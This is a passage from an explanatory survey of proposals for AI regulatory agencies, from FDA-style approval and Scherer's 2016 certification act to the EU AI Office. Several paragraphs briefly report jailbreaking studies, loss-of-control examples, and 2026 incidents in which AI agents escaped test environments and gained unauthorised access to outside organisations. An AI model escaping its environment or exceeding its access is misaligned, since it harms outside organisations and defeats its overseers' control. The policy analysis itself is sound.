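Even here, proof would take a long time. If a car has exactly 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, it has a 5 percent chance of driving about 265 million miles without one. A company whose cars had no fatal accidents would therefore have to drive them that far to meet the standard with 95 percent confidence. A thousand cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than a year to cover that distance. One fatal accident would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles. Injuries are more common, so a car that caused none could meet the injury standard in about 4 million miles.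 The agency might accept injuries as an early indicator, as the FDA sometimes accepts a shrinking tumour as evidence that a cancer drug works.

The software would also change during the test. Thierer and Chilson pointed out that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, and that many reviews would be out of date before they were finished. If every update restarted the test, no version would ever pass. The agency would have to decide which changes were large enough to need new evidence, a problem that hardly arises with a drug, whose molecule stays the same.

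A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single intended use, and a purpose like "answering questions" is too broad to test. A model might be reliable on school arithmetic but dangerous on drug doses, and an average score would hide the difference. There is also no obvious comparison like the accident rate of human drivers.

The agency could approve a list of uses and treat the rest as off-label. Most patients get drugs through a doctor, but anyone can type a question into a chatbot, so the agency would have to watch millions of users or rely on the company to block off-label uses.

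An AI agency could approve the products that companies build on a model instead of the model itself. A tool that reads X-rays has an intended use, and the FDA already reviews such tools. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices using AI by May of that year. This approach would cover a hospital's diagnostic tool, but not a person's request to the underlying model for help with a weapon.

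The agency could also set aside intended use and test the model for specific dangers, as many proposals since 2023 would do. The FDA weighs benefit against harm, so it may approve a toxic cancer drug that helps dying patients enough. An agency that tested only for dangers would have to decide how much danger to allow without weighing it against any benefit.

Tutt's argument for a central agency conflicts with the argument for approval by intended use. Watson can be used in both medicine and finance, which is a reason to have one regulator but also makes Watson hard to approve as a single product.

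### What drug approval takes for granted

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who had written a history of the FDA, asked what conditions drug-style approval needs to work. He defined approval regulation as a system in which a company must experiment on a product before selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. A rule that requires only a fee or a form does not qualify under this definition.

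A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators know what the product is. They also know which company is responsible for it, and companies must register a drug before testing it on people. Regulators know roughly what can go wrong, too. Doctors can detect liver damage and count cases across thousands of patients who took the same substance.

Carpenter found that frontier models do not fit this description well. A technique called low-rank adaptation lets developers modify a large model cheaply, without retraining all of it. Reviewers would have too many modified versions to examine properly if each one needed approval, but a dangerous version could escape review if none did.

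The harms are also harder to measure. Carpenter used a simple model from insurance, in which total harm over a period t is the sum of the costs of the separate events:

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events and each Y is the cost of one. If an average of two events happen each year, at an average cost of $3 million, a regulator can expect $30 million of harm over five years and weigh it against the benefits. No one has the records to make such an estimate for an AI system that takes over a power grid. Carpenter suggested that people and AI systems write detailed accounts of disasters that have not happened, much as armed forces run war games, but warned that an imagined catastrophe should not automatically lead to the strictest rule.

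Carpenter also wondered whether jailbreaking, in which researchers get round a model's safeguards, could serve as an early indicator like tumour size. In a 2023 study, one model often got past another's safeguards in fewer than twenty attempts. Oncologists can check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but nobody has comparable evidence linking jailbreaks to catastrophes.

Another problem is that companies can develop AI in secret. A drug company earns nothing from a medicine it keeps secret, but an AI company can use an unreleased model itself. Carpenter thought regulators might detect large training runs by the computing power and energy they use, and that the high cost of training might leave only a few companies to watch. This approach depends on training remaining expensive.

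Approval also does little once a product is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 five years after approval. This weakness would matter more for a general-purpose model, because many of its uses appear only after release. Carpenter did not rule out approval, but suggested starting with registration and incident reports so that regulators could learn what to measure. Rules for AI might be easier to reverse than drug rules because fewer institutions depend on them. Carpenter acknowledged that a severe enough disaster would leave regulators little chance to learn this way.

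The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) drew on a meeting of specialists in drugs, law and AI, and took no position on whether to create an agency. The report argued that FDA methods suit finished applications much better than the general-purpose models underneath them. For those models it recommended, at a minimum, clear documentation of the training data, and suggested learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. Carpenter had also considered bank stress tests, but knew of no financial regulator that required one before a product's release.

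The institute's strongest argument for the FDA comparison came from one of its advisers, Amy Kapczynski, who argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This partly answers Carpenter's point about unmeasured harms, since an approval rule can push companies to develop the measures needed to apply it. But the process took drug regulators decades. Carpenter's history shows that by 1962, when Congress required proof that drugs were effective, the FDA had already spent years learning to judge effectiveness under an earlier safety law.

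The AI Now Institute also wanted companies to prove that their AI products work, which safety tests alone do not establish. An AI product may work for its buyer but not for the people it is used on. Patients usually take drugs for their own benefit, but employers buy hiring software to use on applicants. The software might save an employer time while rejecting good candidates for no reason.

Even a well-designed approval rule could face a First Amendment challenge. Thierer and Chilson argued that if computer code is speech, algorithms are too. The AI Now Institute expected companies to invoke the amendment's protection of free speech against rules on what a system may produce, and suggested that controls on sale might be legally safer than controls on marketing. The problem is greater for chatbots, which produce text, than for driving software.

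### Other remedies and the agency's fate

In *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman judged both Calo's commission and an FDA for algorithms to be "of limited utility". Large private companies held most of the money and expertise, and she feared that they would govern the technology themselves. She recommended regulating the data that AI systems learn from. In an interview for the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's *Holding Algorithms Accountable* (2020), she added that drug development takes years and ends in approval for a narrow use, while a company can develop an algorithm much faster. She rejected drug-style approval as a solution for all algorithms, though Tutt had not proposed it as one. Data rules would help with hiring software trained on biased records, but they would not show whether a self-driving car can recognise a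 truck.

Doctors and insurers act as a check on drugs from outside government, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug even after the FDA approves it. AI has no equivalent. Sharma (2025), writing in the Washington University Law Review, proposed creating one by making AI engineering a profession like medicine, with a duty to the public. Engineers could then resist an employer's unsafe plans before a product existed, but they would still have no control over what customers did with a general-purpose model after release.

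By contrast, *Certified Safe* argues for seriously considering an approval requirement for frontier models despite the difficulties. It sets out seven steps for governments to take before applying approval rules. This is close to Carpenter's advice to begin with lighter rules, though with approval as the goal.

The comparison with drugs has remained popular. Emilia Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, argued for such an agency from the history of quack medicines, and the psychologist Gary Marcus asked senators for an FDA-like review in 2023. In a January 2022 poll, 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. Tutt had hoped that Congress would learn from the FDA's history and act before a disaster. But Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred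 people, and strengthened it in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects around the world. That history suggests that such powers can last once granted, but not that Congress will grant them before a disaster. Congress has not created an FDA for algorithms, and the White House has since promised that there will be no "FDA for AI".

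## A certification agency backed by liability rules, 2016

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) proposed a certification agency that, unlike Tutt's, could not ban unapproved AI systems. Companies would choose whether to submit a system for certification, and their choice would determine how easily a victim could sue them. Scherer called the law that would create the agency the Artificial Intelligence Development Act and offered it as a starting point for discussion.

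### Why AI is hard to regulate

In the twentieth century, the dangers that most worried regulators came from places like reactors and chemical plants. Only governments and large companies could afford to build them, so officials knew where to look and whom to hold responsible. Scherer thought AI development differed in four ways:

- It is discreet, because people can write code without a large building or special equipment.
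- It is diffuse, because people in several countries can work on the same component.
- It is discrete, because different people can design the components separately, years apart, without knowing how someone will combine them.
- It is opaque, because companies keep their code secret and outsiders may be unable to work out what it does.

One example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes. Some listed locations in Switzerland, France, the United States and India, and the rest listed none. A company that builds a product on such a library relies on strangers who never knew about the product. Regulators would struggle to supervise these contributors in advance, and a court might think it unfair to blame them if the product caused harm.

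Scherer did not think this made regulation hopeless. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and Scherer expected large companies to lead the field, especially if computing power proved crucial. That was a good forecast for frontier models, which few companies can afford to train. It fits less well once a developer publishes a model, because anyone can then download and modify it.

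Even a known developer might escape responsibility. C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer samples, found to pathologists' surprise that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's survival better than the cancer cells did. Developers want such unexpected results. But if a system learns something harmful after its sale, a court might decide that its later experience, not its design, caused the injury, which could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

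### Loss of control and Musk's warnings

Scherer distinguished two ways of losing control of a system. In a local loss of control, the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, but someone else can. In a general loss, nobody can. A general loss would not necessarily be dangerous if the system's goals matched the public's, but Scherer thought such a match hard to achieve. He borrowed an example from a standard AI textbook, in which a system told to minimise human suffering decides to kill everyone, since people will always find ways to suffer. The system might understand what its designers meant and still follow the literal instruction.

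The article also addressed the fear that a system could improve itself until it far surpassed its makers. Scherer wrote that if such systems were possible, governments would have to act before anyone built one. He did not say how likely this was, but argued that ordinary problems of control justified regulation anyway. For example, trading programs already acted too fast for a person to intervene.

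At an MIT event in October 2014, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called AI probably the biggest threat to human existence and favoured "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". Scherer quoted this on the article's second page and found it striking that the alarm came from leaders of the technology industry. In July 2017 Musk went further and urged American state governors to support a regulator that would first study AI and then write rules. Fears of catastrophe, which became prominent in the licensing proposals of 2023, were already part of the case for an AI agency in the 2010s.

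Scherer's act only partly addressed Musk's worry. Its purposes included keeping AI under human control and aligned with human interests, but a company could still sell a system that met neither goal. Scherer conceded that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, a stricter regime like the FDA's might be necessary.

### Dividing the work among three institutions

Scherer designed the act by asking what each part of government does well.

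| Institution | Strengths | Weaknesses | Job under the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Answers to voters and can delegate | Has little expertise and relies on lobbyists and brief hearings | Set the goals, create the agency and ratify its definition of AI |
| Agency | Employs specialists, investigates and can act before harm occurs | Makes rules slowly and is remote from voters | Write standards and certify systems |
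| Courts | Establish what happened in one case and divide responsibility | Act only after harm and hear experts whom the parties pay | Decide lawsuits |

Courts may also overestimate the danger of a new technology, because a jury in a self-driving car case hears about one crash in detail but little about the crashes the software prevented. Agencies may struggle to hire experts, since the people who understand a young technology best are those developing it, and companies can pay them more than a government can. An expert on one kind of AI may also be a poor judge of the next. Scherer still preferred an agency, partly because a group of specialists is harder to fool than a jury.

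John Danaher reviewed this comparison in 2015, before the article appeared in print, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He added that people who fear an existential disaster might welcome courts' tendency to overestimate risk, but that courts would still be too slow.

### How certification would work

An independent board would write the standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm and the means of human control. A company seeking certification would submit its complete source code and test results, and the agency's staff would run their own tests. They could certify a system for certain settings only. A system certified for cars could get a faster review for aircraft, as could a new version of a certified system.

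Companies would need to test their systems before applying, so the act would exempt testing in a closed environment from strict liability. Scherer suggested the rules might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots or on systems above a certain level of computing power. The last restriction resembles later compute thresholds, though it would limit only where a company could test.

The board would also define AI, which Scherer declined to do. Because the definition would determine whom the agency could regulate, Congress would have to approve it. Systems already on sale a year before the act passed would normally be exempt.

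Liability rules would give companies an incentive to apply for certification. Makers, sellers and operators of certified systems would be liable only for negligence, so a victim would have to prove that they had been careless. Those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, which means paying for the harm a product causes however careful they had been. Their liability would also be "joint and several", so the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company could then sue the others for their shares.

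### A 10 million dollar accident

Suppose a delivery robot causes $10 million of harm. The operator, a delivery firm, is bankrupt and uninsured, but the developer is solvent. Suppose also that if both companies were careless, a court would assign 30 percent of the blame to the developer and 70 percent to the operator.

| Situation | Developer owes |
|---|---|
| Uncertified robot, whether or not anyone was careless | $10 million |
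| Certified robot, both careless, in a state where each defendant pays its own share | $3 million |
| Certified robot, both careless, in a state with joint liability | $10 million |
| Certified robot, only the operator careless | Nothing |
| Certified robot, nobody careless | Nothing |

If the robot is uncertified, the developer can seek a contribution from the operator, but it will recover little if the operator is bankrupt. The developer therefore has a reason to choose customers carefully or insist that they buy insurance. If the robot is certified, Scherer leaves the division of liability to ordinary law, which varies by state.

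The act would create a fund, paid for by fees or by Congress, for people who win a lawsuit over a certified system but cannot collect. As Scherer words it, though, the fund pays only if every company that developed or operated the system is insolvent. Here the developer is solvent, so a victim of the operator's carelessness would apparently get nothing. Congress could easily fix that wording. The result in the last row of the table is harder to change because it is part of the bargain. When nobody was careless, certification moves the cost of an accident from the companies to the victim.

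The value of certification to the developer depends on how often accidents happen and how often victims can prove carelessness. Suppose the developer expects a 1 percent chance of this accident each year, and would lose a negligence case one time in four and owe full damages when it lost. Its expected liability is $100,000 a year without certification and $25,000 with it. Certification is worth buying if it costs less than $75,000 a year, including any risk from handing over the source code.

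This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay more than that, so a $100 billion disaster would cost it no more than a $1 billion one. Scherer's scheme therefore suits accidents that companies can afford, and does least about the catastrophes that worried Musk. Compulsory insurance, which Scherer listed as one alternative, would have helped the victim of the bankrupt operator, but insurers also have limits on what they can pay.

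### Danaher's objections

Danaher called the plan clever and probably better than nothing, but thought it neglected two of the problems Scherer described. The first is finding someone to regulate. Joint liability puts pressure on everyone who helps build a commercial product, but a scattered group of developers may have no product to sell. It may also have no money, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter it.

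Danaher's other objection was that if AI systems act in ways their designers cannot foresee, an agency's staff can hardly certify them as safe. Scherer's limits on where a certified system may operate partly address this, because a narrow setting leaves less room for surprises. The objection is stronger for a system that keeps learning after it is sold. Under the act, a judge would decide whether the system that caused harm still matched the certified version and, if not, who had changed it. That works when a dealer alters the software, but Scherer did not explain what should happen when the system has changed itself.

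### Regulatory markets

Congress did not adopt the act, but later writers kept parts of its design. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, first released their proposal for "regulatory markets" in 2019. They cited Scherer on the difficulty of recruiting experts into government and proposed to solve it by having private regulators do the technical work.

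*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a system in which a government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The government then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that result. Finally, it requires each car company to buy the services of one of these regulators. A private regulator might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before a crash. The regulators compete on price and efficiency, and the government suspends or revokes the licence of any that misses the target.

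Unlike Scherer's plan, this plan requires companies to take part and does not reward them with protection from lawsuits. It aims to make safety technology profitable enough to keep up with AI. In the version published in a law journal, Hadfield and Clark (2026) also stress that elected governments should make the choices about values. They think officials too often leave these choices to industry standards bodies.

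A regulator whose customers are the companies it regulates may go easy on them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as private overseers that the government failed to oversee. They answer that officials would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. They also concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a given type of AI, which is close to the situation for frontier models.

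### Private governance for frontier models

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, applied the idea to frontier models in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball, who credits Hadfield and Clark as a major inspiration, restored the exchange of certification for protection from lawsuits. Under his proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers would join voluntarily, and those certified would be immune from tort claims (private lawsuits for injury or loss) for harm caused by a customer's misuse of their models.

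Ball opposed a central government regulator partly because AI threatens the income of powerful professions, including lawyers and doctors. A single agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that hold AI back. He also doubted Congress would fund it properly. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had support from both parties but lacked money and relied on outdated computers.

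Ball's certificate would give developers more protection than Scherer's. If a customer used a certified model to steal 10 million dollars and then went bankrupt, the developer would owe nothing unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Under Scherer's act, ordinary carelessness would be enough to make it liable. Companies that don't seek certification would face existing law under Ball's proposal, instead of the strict liability in Scherer's. Ball's immunity would not cover harm caused by a model that escaped from its developer's own computers.

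Ball's main argument for immunity is that AI is a basic technology like the telephone, and fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. The comparison is imperfect because a company that runs its own model can watch for illegal requests and refuse them, and Ball lists such monitoring among the safeguards he wants. He also notes that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. This gap is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his plan does not include one.

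The commission could revoke a lax private body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose its immunity. This would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body. But if most of the industry had joined the same one, officials might hesitate to impose such a drastic penalty. The industry-funded regulator proposed in 2026 would also be a private body under public supervision, but there would be only one.

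### Scherer's later work

Scherer went on to lead the workers' rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. He is now a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies. The institute's page on him, *Matt Scherer*, describes his subject as how governments should respond when the AI bubble bursts.

Scherer has also become far more dismissive of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he calls fears of extinction speculative and criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for repeating them. As evidence that companies exaggerate what AI can do, he cites a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers by 19 percent, but newer models are much more capable than those in the study. His argument about debt depends less on the technology's limits, since companies could default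 on their loans even if AI did transform the economy, but a few years later than investors expect.

*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 Open Markets Institute report by Scherer, argues that the government should not rescue AI companies that become insolvent. The act he proposed in 2016 included a fund that would have paid the victims of insolvent AI companies.

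## The European robotics agency of 2017 and the AI Office

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked for a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. Like Calo's commission, it would mainly have given advice. The European Union (EU) never created it. Seven years later the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an AI Office inside one of its own departments. Since August 2026 that office has had far greater powers than Parliament requested.

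### What Parliament asked for

The European Commission drafts EU laws, which the European Parliament and member states' governments then amend and pass. Parliament cannot propose a law itself, but it can formally ask the Commission for a draft, as it did in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The Commission may refuse but must give its reasons, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017).

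Mady Delvaux, a centre-left member from Luxembourg, wrote the report behind the resolution. Parliament adopted it on 16 February by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. But the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary on its legislative website, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Despite the large majority, Delvaux was disappointed that right-wing members had removed parts of the text, including its support for a debate on a universal basic income.

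Parliament had two main worries. The first was that some member states were considering their own robot laws, which could leave a maker of driverless cars facing different rules from country to country. The second, which Scherer shared, was that victims might have nobody to sue if a robot caused harm after learning from its own experience.

The request for an agency takes up three of the resolution's 68 paragraphs. Parliament asked the Commission to consider an agency that would supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to the EU and its member states. Regulators and outside experts would monitor robots in every industry, identify good practice and recommend rules. As *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) points out, the agency would not itself have been a regulator.

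The agency might also have kept a register of robots. Parliament wanted makers to register certain categories of advanced robots, and asked the Commission to decide which ones and whether the agency should run the system. The register was mainly meant to help victims of accidents, by giving each robot a number linked to an insurance or compensation fund. If a delivery robot smashed a shop window, for example, the shopkeeper could look up the number to find out who had paid into the fund and how much it would pay for damaged property.

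Parliament's criteria for a "smart" robot include sensors or an exchange of data, the ability to adapt, and "at least a minor physical support", with learning from experience as an optional criterion. A driverless car clearly qualifies, but a chatbot does so only if the computers it runs on count as its physical support, which Parliament is very unlikely to have intended. The register was for machines with bodies, although the agency's name included artificial intelligence.

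### Licences that nobody issued

An annex to the resolution contains a "licence for designers" and a "licence for users". Parliament rightly put the word "licence" in quotation marks in the resolution itself, because both documents are lists of duties, with a few entitlements for users, rather than permissions. Nobody would have applied for one, and no company would have needed one to sell a robot.

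Designers were to build in privacy protection and a kill switch, make a robot's decisions traceable, and ensure that people could tell it was a robot. Users could expect a robot to do the tasks it was designed for, but they were not to collect personal information without explicit consent or turn the robot into a weapon. The user's document resembles a software licence, which sets out what a customer may do with the product.

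Designers were to get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot on people or in a real environment. The committee could later withdraw its approval of a study, but it had no say over sales. The accompanying code of conduct for engineers was voluntary. Parliament wanted to reduce the number of permissions needed for sales, so that a robot requiring testing or market approval would have to obtain it in only one member state.

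### The quarrel over electronic persons

Most of the public argument was about legal personhood for robots rather than the agency. Among six options for dealing with accidents, Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for the damage they caused. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry*, published soon after the committee's draft appeared in January 2017, lists the agency among the practical proposals but describes the passage on electronic persons as the one that "caught everyone's attention".

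Supporters of robot personhood compared it to the legal status of a company, which can own money and be sued without being human. The Milan lawyer Stefania Lucchetti told Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, that neither the maker nor the owner of a fully autonomous robot could sensibly be held responsible for its decisions. In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 countries sent the Commission an open letter calling the proposal "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). Nathalie Nevejans, the French law professor who organised the letter, said the proposal would erase manufacturers' responsibility. The letter eventually had 285 signatories, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), which also notes that official bodies later rejected the idea.

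The two sides disagreed about whether investigators could still trace a robot's mistake to a person. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) describes a seminar at which two legal scholars argued that they could. Even where investigators can't, strict liability, which the resolution also discusses, could make a manufacturer pay for a mistake that nobody could have foreseen.

The critics' worry about manufacturers was sound, but it applied to more than electronic persons. If a warehouse robot with a €1 million fund starts a fire that destroys €10 million of goods, and only the robot is legally responsible, the owner of the goods loses €9 million. Another of the six options would have limited the liability of companies that paid into a compensation fund, which could have left the owner with the same loss without making the robot a legal person.

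Delvaux replied that the experts had read only part of the report. According to Hansens, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that Parliament had asked for a study of the idea and that she preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The text does ask for a study, and it states that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

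### What the Commission did instead

The quarrel drew attention away from the agency, but it was probably not why the proposal failed. The Commission had replied to Parliament in May 2017, eleven months before the open letter, and had not proposed an agency. According to the National Law Review's summary, the initiatives it announced concerned product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding.

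Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, had indicated this approach in the parliamentary debate the day before the vote. He said that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data already applied to robots, and that the Commission was checking whether they needed changes, according to Kalogeraki (2017), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Some members also wanted restraint, including Michał Boni, a Polish centre-right member who supported a register but thought it too early for strong regulation. In the trade press the day after the vote, Heney (2017) warned of more bureaucracy in *European Parliament’s motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy*.

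The Commission turned to a temporary panel for ethical advice. In June 2018 it appointed a High-Level Expert Group with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). The group did some of the work Parliament had wanted from the agency, such as proposing ethics guidelines, but it had no permanent staff to follow the technology afterwards.

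Parliament tried again in October 2020 with three resolutions, on AI ethics, liability and intellectual property. In a draft of the first, Parliament "continues to call" for a European agency, according to amendments collected in Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*. The version Parliament adopted, by 559 votes to 44, was less definite about an agency. It called for a supervisory authority in each member state and left coordination to the Commission or any EU body that might later take on the job. Unlike the 2017 text, it asked for a binding regulation on AI as a whole.

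The Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft would ban some uses of AI and set requirements for high-risk ones, with checks before sale. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission adapted these checks from EU product safety law. National authorities would do most of the enforcement. The draft would also create a European Artificial Intelligence Board of national regulators and the EU's data protection supervisor, chaired by the Commission. The Board would advise and help the authorities apply the law consistently, but would have no power over companies.

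Some scholars still wanted a full agency. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) consulted a range of interested groups, drew up terms of reference for a European Agency for AI, and compared it with the proposed Board. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the draft's focus on particular uses became a problem, because a chatbot has thousands of them. A few companies, most of them American, were also selling the same models in every member state, so it made little sense for 27 national authorities to examine each model separately.

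Legislators therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models and gave the Commission sole power to enforce it. The Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024 inside DG Connect, its digital policy department. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* had suggested in 2020 that DG Connect could do the work Parliament wanted from an agency, without the cost of a new one. The final Act kept the Board as a forum with one representative from each member state.

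### What model makers must do

Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build products on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some of these duties.

The Act sets stricter duties for makers of models with "systemic risk", which it defines broadly as the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

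The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American figure of 10^26. The company in the earlier example, with its 25,000 chips, would reach the European threshold in under five days at full speed, or in about two weeks at a third of that speed. The lower threshold also covered models already on sale. By outside estimates, OpenAI had used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

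Because this is only a presumption, a company above the threshold can argue that its model does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as carrying systemic risk because of its abilities, and can change the threshold as the technology develops. These rules partly answer the usual objection that compute thresholds measure effort instead of danger. But the Commission has to find dangerous models below the threshold itself, because their developers have no duty to report them.

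A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before the model is finished. The developer does not need permission and may release the model without waiting for an answer, which distinguishes the European system from the American licensing proposals of 2023.

The Commission's guidelines also address Carpenter's worry about countless modified versions. A company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. This keeps the number of regulated companies manageable, but a modification that strips out a model's safeguards would normally use far less compute than that.

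### The Office's powers and how it has used them

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its strongest power is to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

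The European Commission calls informal discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". Most makers of the largest models have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet the Act's requirements, and the Office had been discussing compliance with them since 2025. The code gives officials detailed information early, but it also means that much of what they know comes from the companies they supervise.

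In July 2026, before the AI Office's new powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

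The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). Some requests concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of the voluntary discussions or had not published a summary of their training data, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

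OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions about specific incidents, in Anthropic's case a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

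Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to models on the EU market, but the agents were running inside the companies' own tests. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in Europe. If the Act does not cover models before release, the Office has little power over the stage when these failures happened. A permit to develop a model would cover that stage.

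So far the Office has mostly sent letters asking questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* draws a comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of the early cases under it led to a fine in the first year. A few months of letters are therefore weak evidence that the Office is timid.

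The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. It did not change the start date of the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

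The Commission's original proposal for the package, in November 2025, gave the Office a larger role as the only supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. For example, the Office would supervise both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model it runs on.

### How much of the 2017 request came true

| Parliament's request in 2017 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agency with its own budget | An office inside the Commission |
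| Expert advice for the EU and member states | The Office and the Board provide it |
| Monitoring of robots in every industry | The Office mainly supervises general-purpose models |
| A register of advanced robots | No robot register; the Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems and a list of models with systemic risk |
| Voluntary duties for designers | Some are now law, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine |
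| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | Neither exists across the EU; a revised product liability law, which covers software, applies from 9 December 2026 |

The Office meets Parliament's wish for central expertise and consistent rules, but for a different technology. A patient dropped by a care robot would still turn first to national authorities and courts. Many governments have been slow to prepare for their part of the Act. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, although the deadline was the previous August.

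The AI Office has much more power than the agency Parliament requested, partly because it is inside the Commission. Since a judgment of 1958, EU courts have limited how much discretion the Commission can hand to a separate agency. The agency Parliament described could have advised freely, but its legal authority to decide whether a model was too dangerous to sell would have been weak.

The AI Office is less independent than the agency Parliament proposed, which would have had outside experts on its staff and reported to Parliament every year. The Office answers to the Commission, which also promotes European AI companies and negotiates over trade with the United States, where most of the companies the Office supervises are based. A decision to recall an American model would be hard to keep separate from those negotiations.

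## A federal office for facial recognition, 2020, and the algorithmic accountability bills

In May 2020 four computer scientists proposed a federal office that would approve facial recognition systems before companies could sell them in the United States. The software made more mistakes on some groups than others, and people often did not know a camera was identifying them. Legislators had similar worries, but most of their bills relied on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or another existing body.

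### Two forerunners

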